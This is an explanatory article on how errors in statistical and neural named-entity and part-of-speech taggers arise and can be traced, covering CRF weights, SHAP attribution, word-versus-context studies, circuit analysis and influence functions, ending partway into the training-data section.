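# Tracing and debugging errors in statistical language taggers, and what rule-based layers add

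## What is a sequence tagger, and what would it mean to trace its mistakes?

A sequence tagger is a model that labels every token in a text. A token is a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a word. Some taggers mark parts of speech. Others perform named entity recognition (NER), which means finding names and similar spans and giving each a type, such as person or company. One common use is de-identification, which means finding and removing details that would reveal whom a text, often a medical note, is about.

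Early name-finders used patterns that people wrote by hand, while a statistical tagger learns its patterns from text that people have labelled. Many working systems are hybrids, in which both a statistical model and a rule layer affect the output. The rule layer consists of explicit patterns, word lists or constraints, and it runs before, during or after the model. Engineers often defend hybrids by saying that their errors are easier to trace. To judge that claim, we need to know how a tagger chooses a label and what it means to trace an error.

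### Labelling a sentence

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records*, use a short sentence from the medical setting to show what a tagger outputs:

| Harlan | Oneil | is | a | 43 | years | old | gentleman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-NAME | I-NAME | O | O | B-AGE | O | O | O |

B marks the token that begins a span, I marks a later token in the same span, and O marks a token outside any span. A small program then joins each B token to the I tokens that follow it, which gives one name, "Harlan Oneil", and one age, "43".

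The scheme goes back to *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning*, in which Ramshaw and Marcus wanted to mark noun phrases. They chose tags over brackets because brackets have to pair up, while any string of tags can be turned into valid phrases with a simple mapping. Their version used B only for the first word of a phrase that directly followed another phrase. In *Representing Text Chunks*, Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra call that version IOB1 and the one in the table IOB2. In "Hong Kong Monday", where "Hong Kong" and "Monday" are separate phrases, IOB1 gives I, I, B and IOB2 gives B, I, B. The choice had only a minor influence on accuracy in their experiments, but it matters for tracing errors because an O followed directly by an I is normal in IOB1 and illegal in IOB2. A conversion script that assumes the wrong convention can add mistakes that weren't in the model's output.

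### How three kinds of tagger choose labels

A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats the labels as a hidden chain that generates the words. Sutton and McCallum (2010), in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, write the joint probability of a label sequence **y** and a text **x** as

$$p(\mathbf{y},\mathbf{x})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{t-1})\,p(x_t\mid y_t)$$

For each of the $T$ positions, the model multiplies the probability of the label given the previous label by the probability of the word given its label. In *Nymble*, an HMM name-finder built by Bikel, Miller and colleagues in the 1990s, such probabilities are ratios of counts. The chance that a person's name starts after "Mr." is roughly the number of times one did in the training text, divided by the number of times "Mr." occurred. When the counts are low, the system mixes in a coarser estimate. An engineer can therefore trace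 any probability in an HMM back to counts in the training data. However, a plain HMM uses only the identity of each word, which helps very little with a name that never occurred in training. *Nymble* partly addresses this by attaching to each word one of fourteen surface features, such as "all capitals" or "four-digit number".

A conditional random field (CRF) drops the attempt to model where the words come from. It scores whole label sequences for a given text, and can therefore use any number of overlapping clues: capital letters, suffixes, neighbouring words, membership in a list of known names. The form that taggers use, the linear-chain CRF, adds up a score for each candidate sequence and then turns the scores into probabilities:

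$$\operatorname{score}(\mathbf{y},\mathbf{x})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k f_k(y_{t-1},y_t,\mathbf{x}_t),\qquad p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})=\frac{e^{\operatorname{score}(\mathbf{y},\mathbf{x})}}{Z(\mathbf{x})}$$

Here **x** is the text, **y** is a candidate sequence of labels, and $T$ is the number of tokens. $y_t$ is the label at position $t$, and $y_{t-1}$ is the label before it. $\mathbf{x}_t$ is everything in the text that the model uses at position $t$, which may include neighbouring words. Each of the $K$ feature functions $f_k$ has a weight $\theta_k$ and is usually a yes-or-no test with the value 1 or 0, such as "the current word has a capital and the current label is B-NAME". Raising the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the score makes every value positive. $Z(\mathbf{x})$ is the sum of these values over every possible label sequence for the text, and dividing by it makes the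 probabilities add up to one.

Training looks for the weights that make the labelled examples as probable as possible. A feature with a weight of 2 adds 2 to the score of any sequence in which it fires once, making that sequence about 7.4 times as probable relative to the alternatives. A negative weight lowers the score. An HMM's probabilities come from counts, but these weights are all set together, so the weight on capital letters depends on which other features the model has. Sutton and McCallum cite a CRF with 3.8 million features for marking noun phrases.

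Both models still have to find the best sequence of labels. With five labels (B and I for names, B and I for ages, and O), the eight tokens about Harlan Oneil allow 390,625 labellings. Viterbi decoding finds the highest-scoring one without listing them all. It moves through the sentence from left to right. For each label the current token could take, it keeps only the best path ending in that label, along with a record of the previous label. It can discard the other paths to that label because a path's current label is the only part of it that affects later scores. At the last token, the algorithm picks the best remaining path and reads the labels back to the start. For this sentence, it scores 175 transitions between labels. Because the algorithm compares scores for whole sequences, later words can change an earlier label. "New York" alone is a location, but in "New York Times" it is part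 of an organisation.

Newer taggers put a transformer underneath. A transformer is a neural network that turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text as well as on the token itself. *BERT* (2018), which introduced one of the most widely used transformers, describes a very simple tagger on top: the network splits words into pieces, and a classification layer reads the vector of each word's first piece and scores the possible labels. There is no CRF, so nothing ties one label to the next except what the vectors already carry. *Portuguese Named Entity Recognition using BERT-CRF* (2019) puts that tie back. The score of a label sequence becomes

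$$\operatorname{score}(\mathbf{y},\mathbf{x})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_{t,y_t}+\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}A_{y_{t-1},y_t}$$

where $T$ is again the number of tokens, $P_{t,y_t}$ is the network's score for label $y_t$ at token $t$, and $A_{y_{t-1},y_t}$ is a learned score for moving from one label to the next, with $y_0$ and $y_{T+1}$ standing for the start and end of the sentence. With four entity types there are nine labels, and with start and end the table $A$ has 121 entries. Anyone can print it and read it. The scores in $P$ come out of a network that has 110 million parameters in the smaller version of BERT.

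### Counting mistakes

Researchers usually score taggers on whole entities. Suppose a text contains ten names, and a tagger marks eight spans, six of them correctly. Precision, the share of predicted entities that are right, is 6/8, or 0.75. Recall, the share of true entities that the tagger found, is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. Papers often multiply all three by 100.

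In *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder set up the best-known NER benchmark, using Reuters news stories from 1996. They count an entity as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. Marking only "Harlan" in "Harlan Oneil" therefore counts as two errors, a wrong span and a missing one.

F1 also doesn't show what kind of mistake occurred. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, sorted the mistakes of three of the strongest taggers on the CoNLL-2003 test set into missed entities, spurious entities, wrong boundaries and wrong types. Boundary errors were the largest group, at 39.0%. For instance, all three taggers wrongly joined "UK" and "Department of Transport" into one name. Sorting mistakes this way doesn't identify what caused them.

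### Where a tagging error can come from

When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, the fault is usually in a line of code that a programmer can find and correct. A tagger can give a wrong answer even when all its code works as intended.

Some errors arise before the tagger runs, when the text is split into tokens and sentences. Zhao and colleagues found medical notes in which "Dr.Smith" was a single token, though only "Smith" is the name. A tagger that labels whole tokens cannot output "Smith", whatever its weights. Splitting the text more finely reduced the rate of such mismatches to 0.22%. In the CoNLL-2003 test set, Rueda and colleagues counted 27 faulty hyphens, almost all in sports reports, where the name of a sport and an athlete's surname form one token, as in "SKIING-GOETSCHL". They also found a sentence break in the middle of "National Basketball Association".

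Other errors come from the training labels. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) describes a tagger that mislabelled "Manchester United" as a location. Annotators had often wrongly marked the city names inside football clubs' names as locations in the training data, and the tagger had learned from those labels.

A tagger may also make a mistake because its training data contains nothing similar. On the corrected test set of Rueda and colleagues, the three taggers found between 98.5% and 99.2% of the names that appeared in the training data, and between 94.0% and 94.6% of those that did not. Financial reports were especially hard, with obscure companies, commodity grades and a ship called Algoa Day, often in tables without context.

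Other errors come from what the model learned from its examples. All three taggers labelled "Manitoba" a location in a line about hog prices, where it was short for Manitoba Pork, an organisation named earlier in the same document. They seem to have given the word's usual meaning more weight than the context in the document. Stanislawek, Wróblewska and colleagues (2019), in *Named Entity Recognition*, catalogued the errors of five systems on the same benchmark, and taggers of that generation also struggled when the right label depended on another mention in the document. The taggers in the 2024 comparison also marked "West Coast" as a location, against the annotation guidelines, and Rueda and colleagues thought the capital letters were "most likely" the cause. That is a sensible guess from the outputs, but nobody had looked inside the models to check it.

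Viterbi decoding is exact for a linear-chain CRF, so if the output is wrong, the wrong sequence had the highest score and the error lies in the scores, not the decoding. Decoding can itself cause errors when a tagger picks each label separately, because it can then produce an illegal sequence, such as an I-PER (inside a person's name) directly after an O. A constraint on the decoder can prevent this.

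Finally, the tagger may be right and the test label wrong. Rueda and colleagues corrected 457 labels in the CoNLL-2003 test set, along with faulty tokens and sentence breaks, and scored the three taggers again without retraining them. Their F1 scores rose from 93.64 to 95.98, from 94.44 to 97.10 and from 93.88 to 96.50. Between 37% and 48% of each tagger's distance from a perfect score had therefore come from errors in the test set. *Annotation Errors and NER* (2024) reports gains of 1.01 to 1.6 points after corrections to the OntoNotes 5.0 corpus, but the researchers also retrained the taggers on the corrected data, so those gains reflect both better training and more accurate scoring.

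Some reference labels cannot be corrected because people disagree about what they should be. In a sentence about Japan defending its Asian Cup title, the original guidelines label "Japan" a location, since national teams go by the name of the country. An earlier corrected version of the corpus changed such teams to organisations, while Rueda and colleagues kept to the original guidelines. The two versions differ on 494 token labels in the test set. A tagger that labels "Japan" an organisation here is correct under one version and wrong under the other, so there is no error to trace until someone settles the definition.

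### Three questions inside "traceable"

With so many possible causes, an engineer who asks for a trace may want any of three answers.

Tracing a mistake can mean identifying the component that produced it. This is trivial for a tagger on its own, but a hybrid system needs a detailed log. *A Hybrid Method for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026) describes a system that runs rules beside a neural tagger, then uses further rules to redraw the tagger's spans and copy a label across the whole phrase. A span in the final output may therefore get its type from the network and its boundaries from a rule. In Zhao and colleagues' system, two statistical taggers and a rule-based one each propose entities, and a separate classifier chooses among them. A log can show which tagger proposed a span, but the classifier's choice is itself a learned decision.

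Tracing a mistake can also mean finding out why the component produced that output. A rule produces an output because the text matched its pattern. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) uses a language model to write rules and stores each rule with its precision on held-out examples, meaning labelled text that was not used to write the rule. One of its rules for quantities also matched court case numbers such as 1432/03, because they look like fractions. Anyone who reads the pattern can understand the mistake. For a statistical tagger, "why" is vaguer. It could mean which words in the sentence most affected the score, what the network computed, or, as Jain and colleagues interpret it, which training examples were behind the prediction.

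The last question is what change would repair the error. Some repairs don't require knowing the cause. A rule that always tags "Manchester United" as an organisation fixes that one error, but it leaves the bad training labels in place, so the tagger may still get other football clubs wrong. Even when the cause is known, the repair can be uncertain. The flaw in the quantity rule is obvious, yet a narrower pattern might miss real fractions. Kovács and colleagues therefore accept a new rule only if F1 on held-out examples does not fall or precision improves. Full debugging means finding the cause, repairing it and checking that the repair broke nothing else.

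Advocates of rules tend to treat these questions as one. Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013) defend the software industry's preference for rules in *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!* They list "easy to trace and fix the cause of errors" among the advantages of rules and "opaque" among the drawbacks of machine learning. Kovács and colleagues go further, arguing that in fields such as medicine, law and finance nobody can certify a prediction without tracing it to an explicit pattern. Both papers argue for systems that consist of rules. Builders of hybrids apply the argument to systems in which a statistical tagger still supplies many of the labels, which requires a larger inference.

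The argument for rule layers, which remains to be tested, is that adding one makes a statistical tagger easier to debug and therefore more reliable. The reasoning is that people can read and edit rules, so when the hybrid makes a mistake, an engineer can identify the rule responsible, understand why it fired and correct it, which nobody can do with a learned weight.

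## Can anyone say what a tagger has learned?

An engineer can print every learned weight in a CRF, sort them, and look up the ones that applied to a sentence the tagger got wrong, but those weights may not explain the error.

### Reading the weights of a CRF

Suppose a CRF tags "New York" as a location and "Times" as O, when the three tokens name one organisation. Let **y** be the sequence it chose and **y**′ the correct one. Both probabilities have the same divisor, $Z(\mathbf{x})$, which cancels in their ratio:

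$$\log\frac{p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})}{p(\mathbf{y}'\mid\mathbf{x})}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\big(F_k(\mathbf{y},\mathbf{x})-F_k(\mathbf{y}',\mathbf{x})\big)$$

Here $F_k$ is the number of times feature $k$ fires in a sequence. Wherever the two sequences have the same labels, the features cancel too. In an invented example, the remaining terms are +3.0 for "York" with a location label, −1.5 for "Times" with an organisation label, and −1.0 for the step from one organisation token to the next. The total is +0.5, so the wrong sequence is about 1.6 times as probable as the right one.

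This accounts for all the arithmetic and lets the engineer see which evidence outweighed which. It also shows why nobody can explain a label from its own token alone. If the weight on "Times" were 2.1 instead of 1.5, the label on "York" would change from location to organisation, though nothing about "York" had changed. Some features depend directly on neighbouring labels. *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning* (Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum, 2006) gives the example of a feature that fires only if the previous label is "adjective", the current label is "proper noun" and the current word begins with a capital. Its weight counts only when the previous label is "adjective", so it doesn't measure how strongly a capital letter alone indicates a proper noun.

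The arithmetic also leaves the weights themselves unexplained. Take two overlapping features for the label B-NAME: the word is in a list of surnames, and the word follows "Dr". Suppose that in the training text every listed surname follows "Dr", and every word after "Dr" is a listed surname. The two features then always fire together, and only the sum of their weights affects how well the model fits. If the best sum is 3, these three pairs of weights fit the training text equally well:

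| Weight on "listed surname" | Weight on "follows Dr" | Score when both fire | Score for a listed surname without "Dr" | Score for an unlisted word after "Dr" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The pairs of weights behave differently on new text. If the other evidence favours O by 2, a tagger using the first or third pair finds a listed surname without "Dr", but one using the second pair misses it. The third pair's weight on "Dr" is negative, so anyone reading it would conclude that "Dr" counts against a name.

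Training usually includes a penalty on the squares of the weights, as it did for Sutton and colleagues, and this penalty selects the second pair (1.5² + 1.5² is 4.5, against 9 and 17 for the others). The training text contained no evidence about the surname list on its own, but an engineer who traces a missed surname in that model will find a modest weight of 1.5 on the list and may take it as a sign that the list is weak evidence.

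Real features rarely overlap so neatly, and a strong one tends to keep a model from learning to use several weak ones. Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data with logistic regression, the simpler classifier that a CRF extends to sequences. Ten weak features jointly determined how likely each answer was, and one extra feature summarised them in a single number. After training the classifier on 1,000 examples, they removed the extra feature at test time. Removing it made no difference when it had been only faintly informative, but the classifier did much worse without it when it had been highly informative, even though the ten weak features still held the same information.

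They then tried a remedy on the CoNLL-2003 news data. A single CRF with all their features reached an F1 of 85.45. They then trained two CRFs with the same basic features, adding word fragments to one and lists of names to the other, and took a weighted average of the two sets of weights. F1 rose to 86.61. The averaged model has the same form as the single CRF, so ordinary training could in principle have found its weights. Two CRFs with the same features and training text can therefore have different weights, and the weights that ordinary training finds aren't necessarily the best for new text. A low weight on a name list may mean that such lists are poor evidence, or only that another feature already accounted for the same names during training. An engineer has to remove the other feature and retrain to find out which.

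### Scoring the words in the sentence

A transformer tagger has no list of named features to print. One alternative is input attribution, which gives each word in the sentence a score for its effect on the output. A common method is SHAP. As *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes it, SHAP masks or removes tokens, records how the output changes, and divides the credit as game theorists divide a payoff among players. The score of token $i$ is

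$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big)$$

where $N$ is the set of all tokens, $S$ is any subset without token $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's score for the label when only the tokens in $S$ are visible. The fraction turns the sum into an average over every order in which the tokens could appear one by one. A sentence of 20 tokens has 1,048,576 subsets, so in practice the software samples them.

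Suppose a tagger is scoring the name label for "Oneil" in the text "Dr Oneil MD". Either title adds 2.5 to the score, but having both adds no more than having one. "Oneil" itself adds 1.5, for a total of 4. SHAP gives "Oneil" 1.5 and splits the 2.5 evenly between the titles, 1.25 each. "Oneil" therefore gets the largest share, although "Dr" alone would produce a higher score than "Oneil" alone. Overlapping evidence is a problem here, as it was in the CRF.

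It also isn't obvious how to check such an explanation. The sufficiency test keeps only the words the explanation picks out and measures how far the score falls; a small fall is good. The comprehensiveness test removes those words instead, and a large fall is good. In the example, the score falls by 1.5 when only "Dr" is kept and by 2.5 when only "Oneil" is kept, so "Dr" is the better one-word explanation by sufficiency. But removing "Dr" doesn't lower the score, because "MD" is still there, while removing "Oneil" lowers it by 1.5, so "Oneil" is better by comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats such reversals as a practical problem for anyone who develops or audits explanations, since the literature offers several tests that can disagree in this way.

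Tagging makes this harder. *DeformAr* (2025), a study of NER errors in Arabic and English, notes that attribution methods for text classification don't carry over directly, because in NER every token has its own label. If a tagger marks only "Harlan" in "Harlan Oneil", an engineer has to decide whether to explain the first token's label, the second token's label, or the difference between two whole sequences. *Explanation-Guided Medical Named Entity Recognition with Stability and Boundary Awareness* (2026) reports that SHAP's estimates fluctuate in sequence labelling and that explanations around boundary tokens are unreliable. It also finds that LIME, a related method that fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of a sentence, is often unstable. Boundary errors were the largest group in Rueda and colleagues' count, so attribution may be weakest on the errors that strong taggers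 make most often.

### Names or context?

There is a clearer answer to the coarser question of which kind of evidence taggers use, the name itself or its context. The name "Jane" is itself a clue that it refers to a person, while the context in "X abdicated the throne" shows that X must be a person, whatever the name is. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied this question in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* by building versions of taggers that had access to only one kind of evidence.

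Their simplest word-only tagger was a table that gave each word its most frequent label in the training data. A better one used GloVe vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used similarly in a huge body of web text, so that a new name can resemble a known one. The context-only tagger used an LSTM, a network that reads words in order, to summarise the text on either side of a word without including the word itself. A CRF then chose the labels. They also trained one version of BERT on isolated words. To test context, they took the ordinary version and replaced one word at a time with a placeholder.

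The scores below are F1 per token, not per entity. The Wikipedia column gives scores for taggers trained on CoNLL-2003. MUC-6 is an older set of news text.

| Evidence available | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-CRF: word and context | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| Lookup table: word only | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| GloVe vectors: word only | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| LSTM-CRF: context only | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
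| BERT: word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
| BERT: word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT: context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

Taggers do much better with words alone than with context alone, at least on CoNLL-2003. One reason is that 64.60% of the entity tokens in the CoNLL test set also occur in its training set, compared with 41.55% of those in the Wikipedia text. Some of the context that taggers use is also specific to the collection. In the CoNLL test set, 32.37% of organisations appear in sports results such as "France 0 Italy 1", and in the MUC-6 test set, 35.08% of people follow a title such as "Mr.". The figures for context-only BERT probably understate what it can do, because the placeholder never appeared during fine-tuning.

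Agarwal and colleagues also built a tagger with two gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale the word's vector and the context's vector before the network adds them. On entities, the context gate averaged 0.906 whether the label was right or wrong, while the word gate averaged 0.831 when the label was right and 0.651 when it was wrong. They conclude that taggers rely too much on the word. The numbers would also fit another explanation, that the word gate is lower for unfamiliar words, which are harder to label. BERT instead has an attention value for every word piece in each attention head. When they reduced these values to one number for the word and one for the context, by taking either the maximum or the mean, the two numbers were about the same every time.

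One experiment tested whether a tagger could do much better from context. Three people guessed the types of 200 words that the context-only LSTM-CRF had labelled wrongly, seeing each sentence with the word blanked out. The majority was right in 47 cases (23.5%) and agreed on a wrong type in 55.5%. In the other 21% there was no majority. As a check, people also guessed the types of 20 words that the tagger had labelled correctly, and they got 17 right. So most of the tagger's errors occurred because the sentence didn't contain the answer, not because the tagger failed to understand it.

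Context-only BERT was right on 65.9% of the cases that people could solve and 49.3% of those they couldn't. It must have picked up regularities that human readers don't notice or don't know about. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that similar contexts appeared in the training data.

Their final experiments used an oracle, a hypothetical method that always picks a correct tagger if there is one. With full, word-only and context-only BERT to choose from, the oracle scored 96.5 on CoNLL-2003, where full BERT scored 92.5. On Wikipedia it scored 90.1 against 75.2. Combining the two context-only taggers this way gave 83.7 on CoNLL-2003, though neither reached 60 alone. An oracle uses the correct answers to choose, and with only five possible labels some of its gains are luck, so nobody should expect a real system to reach these scores. They do show that full BERT made many errors where part of the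 evidence would have led to the right label.

An engineer can use this to test a single error by hiding the word, tagging the sentence again and checking whether the label changes. The test would suit an error in *From BERT to T5* (2026), where BERT labelled "HA - ha" a location in a joke about people who live in "the country of HA - ha". The likely cause is the three words before it, and masking "HA - ha" would test that. The method has already given a useful result for the false location "West Coast", which Rueda and colleagues tentatively attributed to capital letters. Both of Agarwal and colleagues' context-only taggers labelled the hidden word in "the West ___" a location, so the capital in "Coast" wasn't needed in those two models, though the capital in "West" may still have mattered.

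### Which entities go wrong

Another approach is to look for what many errors have in common. Fu, Liu and Neubig (2020), in *Interpretable Multi-dataset Evaluation for Named Entity Recognition*, grouped test entities by each of eight properties, including entity length, sentence length, and how often the entity occurred in the training data. They computed F1 for every group, using 12 taggers and six datasets.

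One of the properties, label consistency, is the share of an entity's occurrences in the training data that have the same label as in the test sentence. If annotators marked "Manchester" as an organisation in three of its ten training occurrences, and it's an organisation in the test sentence, its consistency is 0.3. Label consistency and entity length were closely related to F1 on all six datasets. Taggers did worse on entities with inconsistent labels and on long ones. The frequency of the individual words in the training data predicted F1 less reliably. BERT also did worst on entities with inconsistent labels and on rare ones.

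The best choice of output layer also depended on label consistency. Adding a CRF improved results on long entities in the three datasets with the least consistent labels. In the other three, it brought no significant gain on long entities and was sometimes worse than a simple classification layer.

Correlations like these don't reveal causes, since an inconsistent entity may also be rare or ambiguous. Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether more context would help BERT distinguish the different uses of a name, giving it up to ten consecutive sentences at a time instead of one. F1 rose from 66.35 to 76.42 on web text, and it also rose on every other dataset except one of tweets, where neighbouring messages have little to do with each other. Inconsistent entities gained the most, which is good evidence that missing context was part of their problem. Long entities didn't benefit, and in three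 of the five remaining datasets they got worse. *ExplainaBoard* (2021) later turned the method into a public leaderboard, with results for 74 NER models. The method is a good way for an engineer to decide what to work on next, but it can't explain why a tagger got one particular name wrong.

Taggers fail on straightforward sentences as well as on confusing input such as inconsistent names. Wahde, Suvanto and Della Vedova, in *A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-speech Taggers*, tested taggers that mark words as nouns, verbs and so on, and found that they often failed on simple cases. In "He was hired to bus tables", three taggers marked "bus" as a noun. In "I go to church every day", two marked "church" as a verb. A follow-up, *Part-of-Speech Taggers Make Errors on Unambiguous Sentences* (2025), collected sentences that people can label easily but on which at least one standard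 tagger makes exactly one mistake. One is "then the telephone rang", where a neural tagger labelled "rang" a noun and left the sentence without a verb.

Suvanto (2025) explains in *Enhancing glass-box methods for part-of-speech tagging and text classification* that four older taggers helped to select the difficult sentences, so their low scores are not very informative. The neural tagger, which had no part in the selection, had an accuracy of 0.868 on the first collection (2,227 sentences) and 0.946 on the second (1,123 sentences), while such taggers usually score about 0.97. This comparison is still somewhat unfair to the neural tagger, because the usual figure covers every word, including thousands of easy ones like "the". The figures here cover only one word per sentence, in sentences chosen for their difficulty, so they don't estimate how often taggers fail on ordinary text.

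The examples matter more than the averages. An older analysis, *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, concluded that better learning methods and features would add little, and that the largest gains would come from better linguistic definitions. But a tagger doesn't need a better definition of a verb to tag "the telephone rang" correctly. Suvanto suggests several causes for such errors: training texts that are more than 30 or even 50 years old, no general knowledge that a sentence normally needs a verb, and misleading similarities, such as the "to" before both "bus" and "church". These are all plausible, but Suvanto inferred them from the taggers' outputs.

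### Do circuits explain errors?

To get beyond such guesses, some researchers look inside the network for circuits, small parts that might produce a particular behaviour. In a transformer, these parts are often attention heads, which move information from one token to another. To test a circuit, researchers leave it running and replace the activations (the numbers the network computes) everywhere else, for example with averages over other texts. If the output hardly changes, they consider the circuit a faithful explanation.

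In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (September 2026) asked whether circuits that pass this test also reproduce the model's mistakes. Their main example was a task in which GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, has to work out who receives something. A typical prompt is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", and the right continuation is "Sara". They compared only the model's scores for the two names, and it scored the wrong one higher in 884 of 100,000 prompts.

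An earlier team had found a circuit of 26 heads for this task by hand. Some of its heads detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and some copy the other name to the output. Zhang and colleagues tested it along with circuits from three automatic search methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, all of which look for parts that reproduce the model's whole output, mistakes included. With averages in place of all outside activations, the results were:

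| Circuit | Same choice as the model when the model was right | Same choice when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two names to choose from, a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's error gives the right answer. A one-line rule, "choose the name that occurs once", would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. The circuit found by hand is close to that rule, so it explains the task better than it explains the model. Ordinary evaluation doesn't reveal this because errors make up less than 1% of the prompts, and the circuit still matches the model about 98.8% of the time overall.

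Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the circuit was missing. They added heads at particular positions in the prompt, 63 additions in all, and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts that included 225 errors. The share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its match on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, with the same drop on correct answers, reproduced 20.4%. The gain therefore came from these particular heads, not from extra size or a general bias towards the wrong name.

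The researchers could also identify what many of the errors depended on. With the added heads, the circuit reproduced 137 errors. When the researchers replaced the information those heads took from the object, so that "bone" became "snack", the circuit switched to the right name in 107 of them. The object Courtney gave away has no bearing on who received it, but it altered the signals that normally suppress the repeated name. This traces an error through a network from an irrelevant word to a wrong output, but it covers only one circuit in one small model and doesn't reveal which property of "bone" caused the error.

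The gap was smaller in some settings, sometimes largely because the circuit reproduced fewer correct answers. When the researchers filled in activations from another prompt instead of averages, the circuit found by hand reproduced 40.6% of errors, but its match on correct answers fell to 91.2%. Under the same conditions, EAP-IG reproduced 51.4% of errors and 97.8% of correct answers. In a second task, a small model had to predict the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. There the same change cut the gap for another hand-found circuit from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because its match on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. An EAP-IG circuit for that task, tested with averages, reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers, 69.4% against 65.6%. On the names task, giving errors half the total weight in the search for a circuit raised ACDC's average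 match on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered it on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Close calls explain much of why errors are hard to reproduce in some tasks, but very little of it in the names task, which has the best-known circuit. A model's margin is the difference between its two highest scores for possible answers. When the margin is small, any disturbance can change the answer, right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that had a similar margin. In one set of multiple-choice science questions, this eliminated the gap between how often a circuit reproduced correct answers and how often it reproduced errors. A circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1, a much larger language model, reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of those with matched margins, compared with 54.9% of the errors. For another model, Gemma 2, gaps of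 15 to 21 points remained on an easier set of questions. In the names task, the gap remained for all four circuits under all three ways of replacing activations. With activations replaced by averages, the hand-found circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the close correct answers and 14.8% of the errors.

All of these were word-prediction, arithmetic or multiple-choice tasks. GPT-2 reads from left to right and picks a single next word, while a BERT tagger reads in both directions and labels every token. We can reasonably infer that circuits for taggers would also miss errors, but there is little direct evidence. Jain and colleagues, who use influence functions instead of circuits to trace predictions to training examples, wrote in 2022 that there had been comparatively little work on interpreting sequence taggers.

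Work on classifiers comes somewhat closer. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) examined a text classifier that used people's names as a shortcut to its answer. Layers at the name's position retrieved information about the name, and attention heads later in the network used it to shift the predicted class. A tagger that relies on familiar names might work similarly, but that would need to be checked.

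The network closest to a tagger is Laya, a relative of BERT that answers questions by choosing among options, each with a name and a description. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) moved each name onto another option's description. Their fine-tuned version of Laya then chose by name instead of description on 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking attention from each option's marker to its name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 cut this to 16.2%, while accuracy on unaltered questions stayed at about 90%. They had found a cause of error inside the network and mostly removed it, although the questions were synthetic and they tested only one architecture.

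Khan and colleagues had wrongly predicted that the network would read the names in its first third, and 9 of the 12 predictions they could score were wrong. No single head was responsible for the shortcut; the largest effect of any one head was 8.8 points. They also tried to remove the shortcut by fine-tuning the network on extra examples, some of which had names on the wrong descriptions. The network then followed the name on only 10.9% of the full set of 951 questions, compared with 58.8% before. But when they blocked attention to the descriptions in networks trained this way, the shortcut came back, at 56% to 58%, so the new examples had added a stronger route without removing the old one.

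## Can an error be traced to training data and then repaired?

A training sentence is much easier to read than a network's activations, and anyone who finds a wrong label in it can correct it. Finding the sentence that caused an error is the hard part, because a tagger learns from all its training sentences together, and CoNLL-2003 has 14,041 of them.

### Estimating the effect of one example

The most direct test is to delete a training example, train the tagger again and see whether the error goes away. Jain and colleagues start from this idea. Training looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss over $N$ training examples as small as possible:

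$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\bar L(\theta),\qquad \bar L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}L(z_n,\theta)$$

Here $z_n$ is a training sentence with its labels. The loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to those labels, so it is 0 when the model is certain of the right answer and grows as the model becomes less sure of it. If $\hat\theta_{-k}$ stands for the weights after training without example $k$, the exact influence of that example on a test sentence $z$ is

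$$L(z,\hat\theta_{-k})-L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive result means the tagger does worse without the example, so the example was helping, and a negative result means the example was doing harm. Testing every CoNLL-2003 sentence this way would take 14,041 rounds of training, or more than a year at the 45 minutes per round that Jain and colleagues needed to train their transformer tagger.

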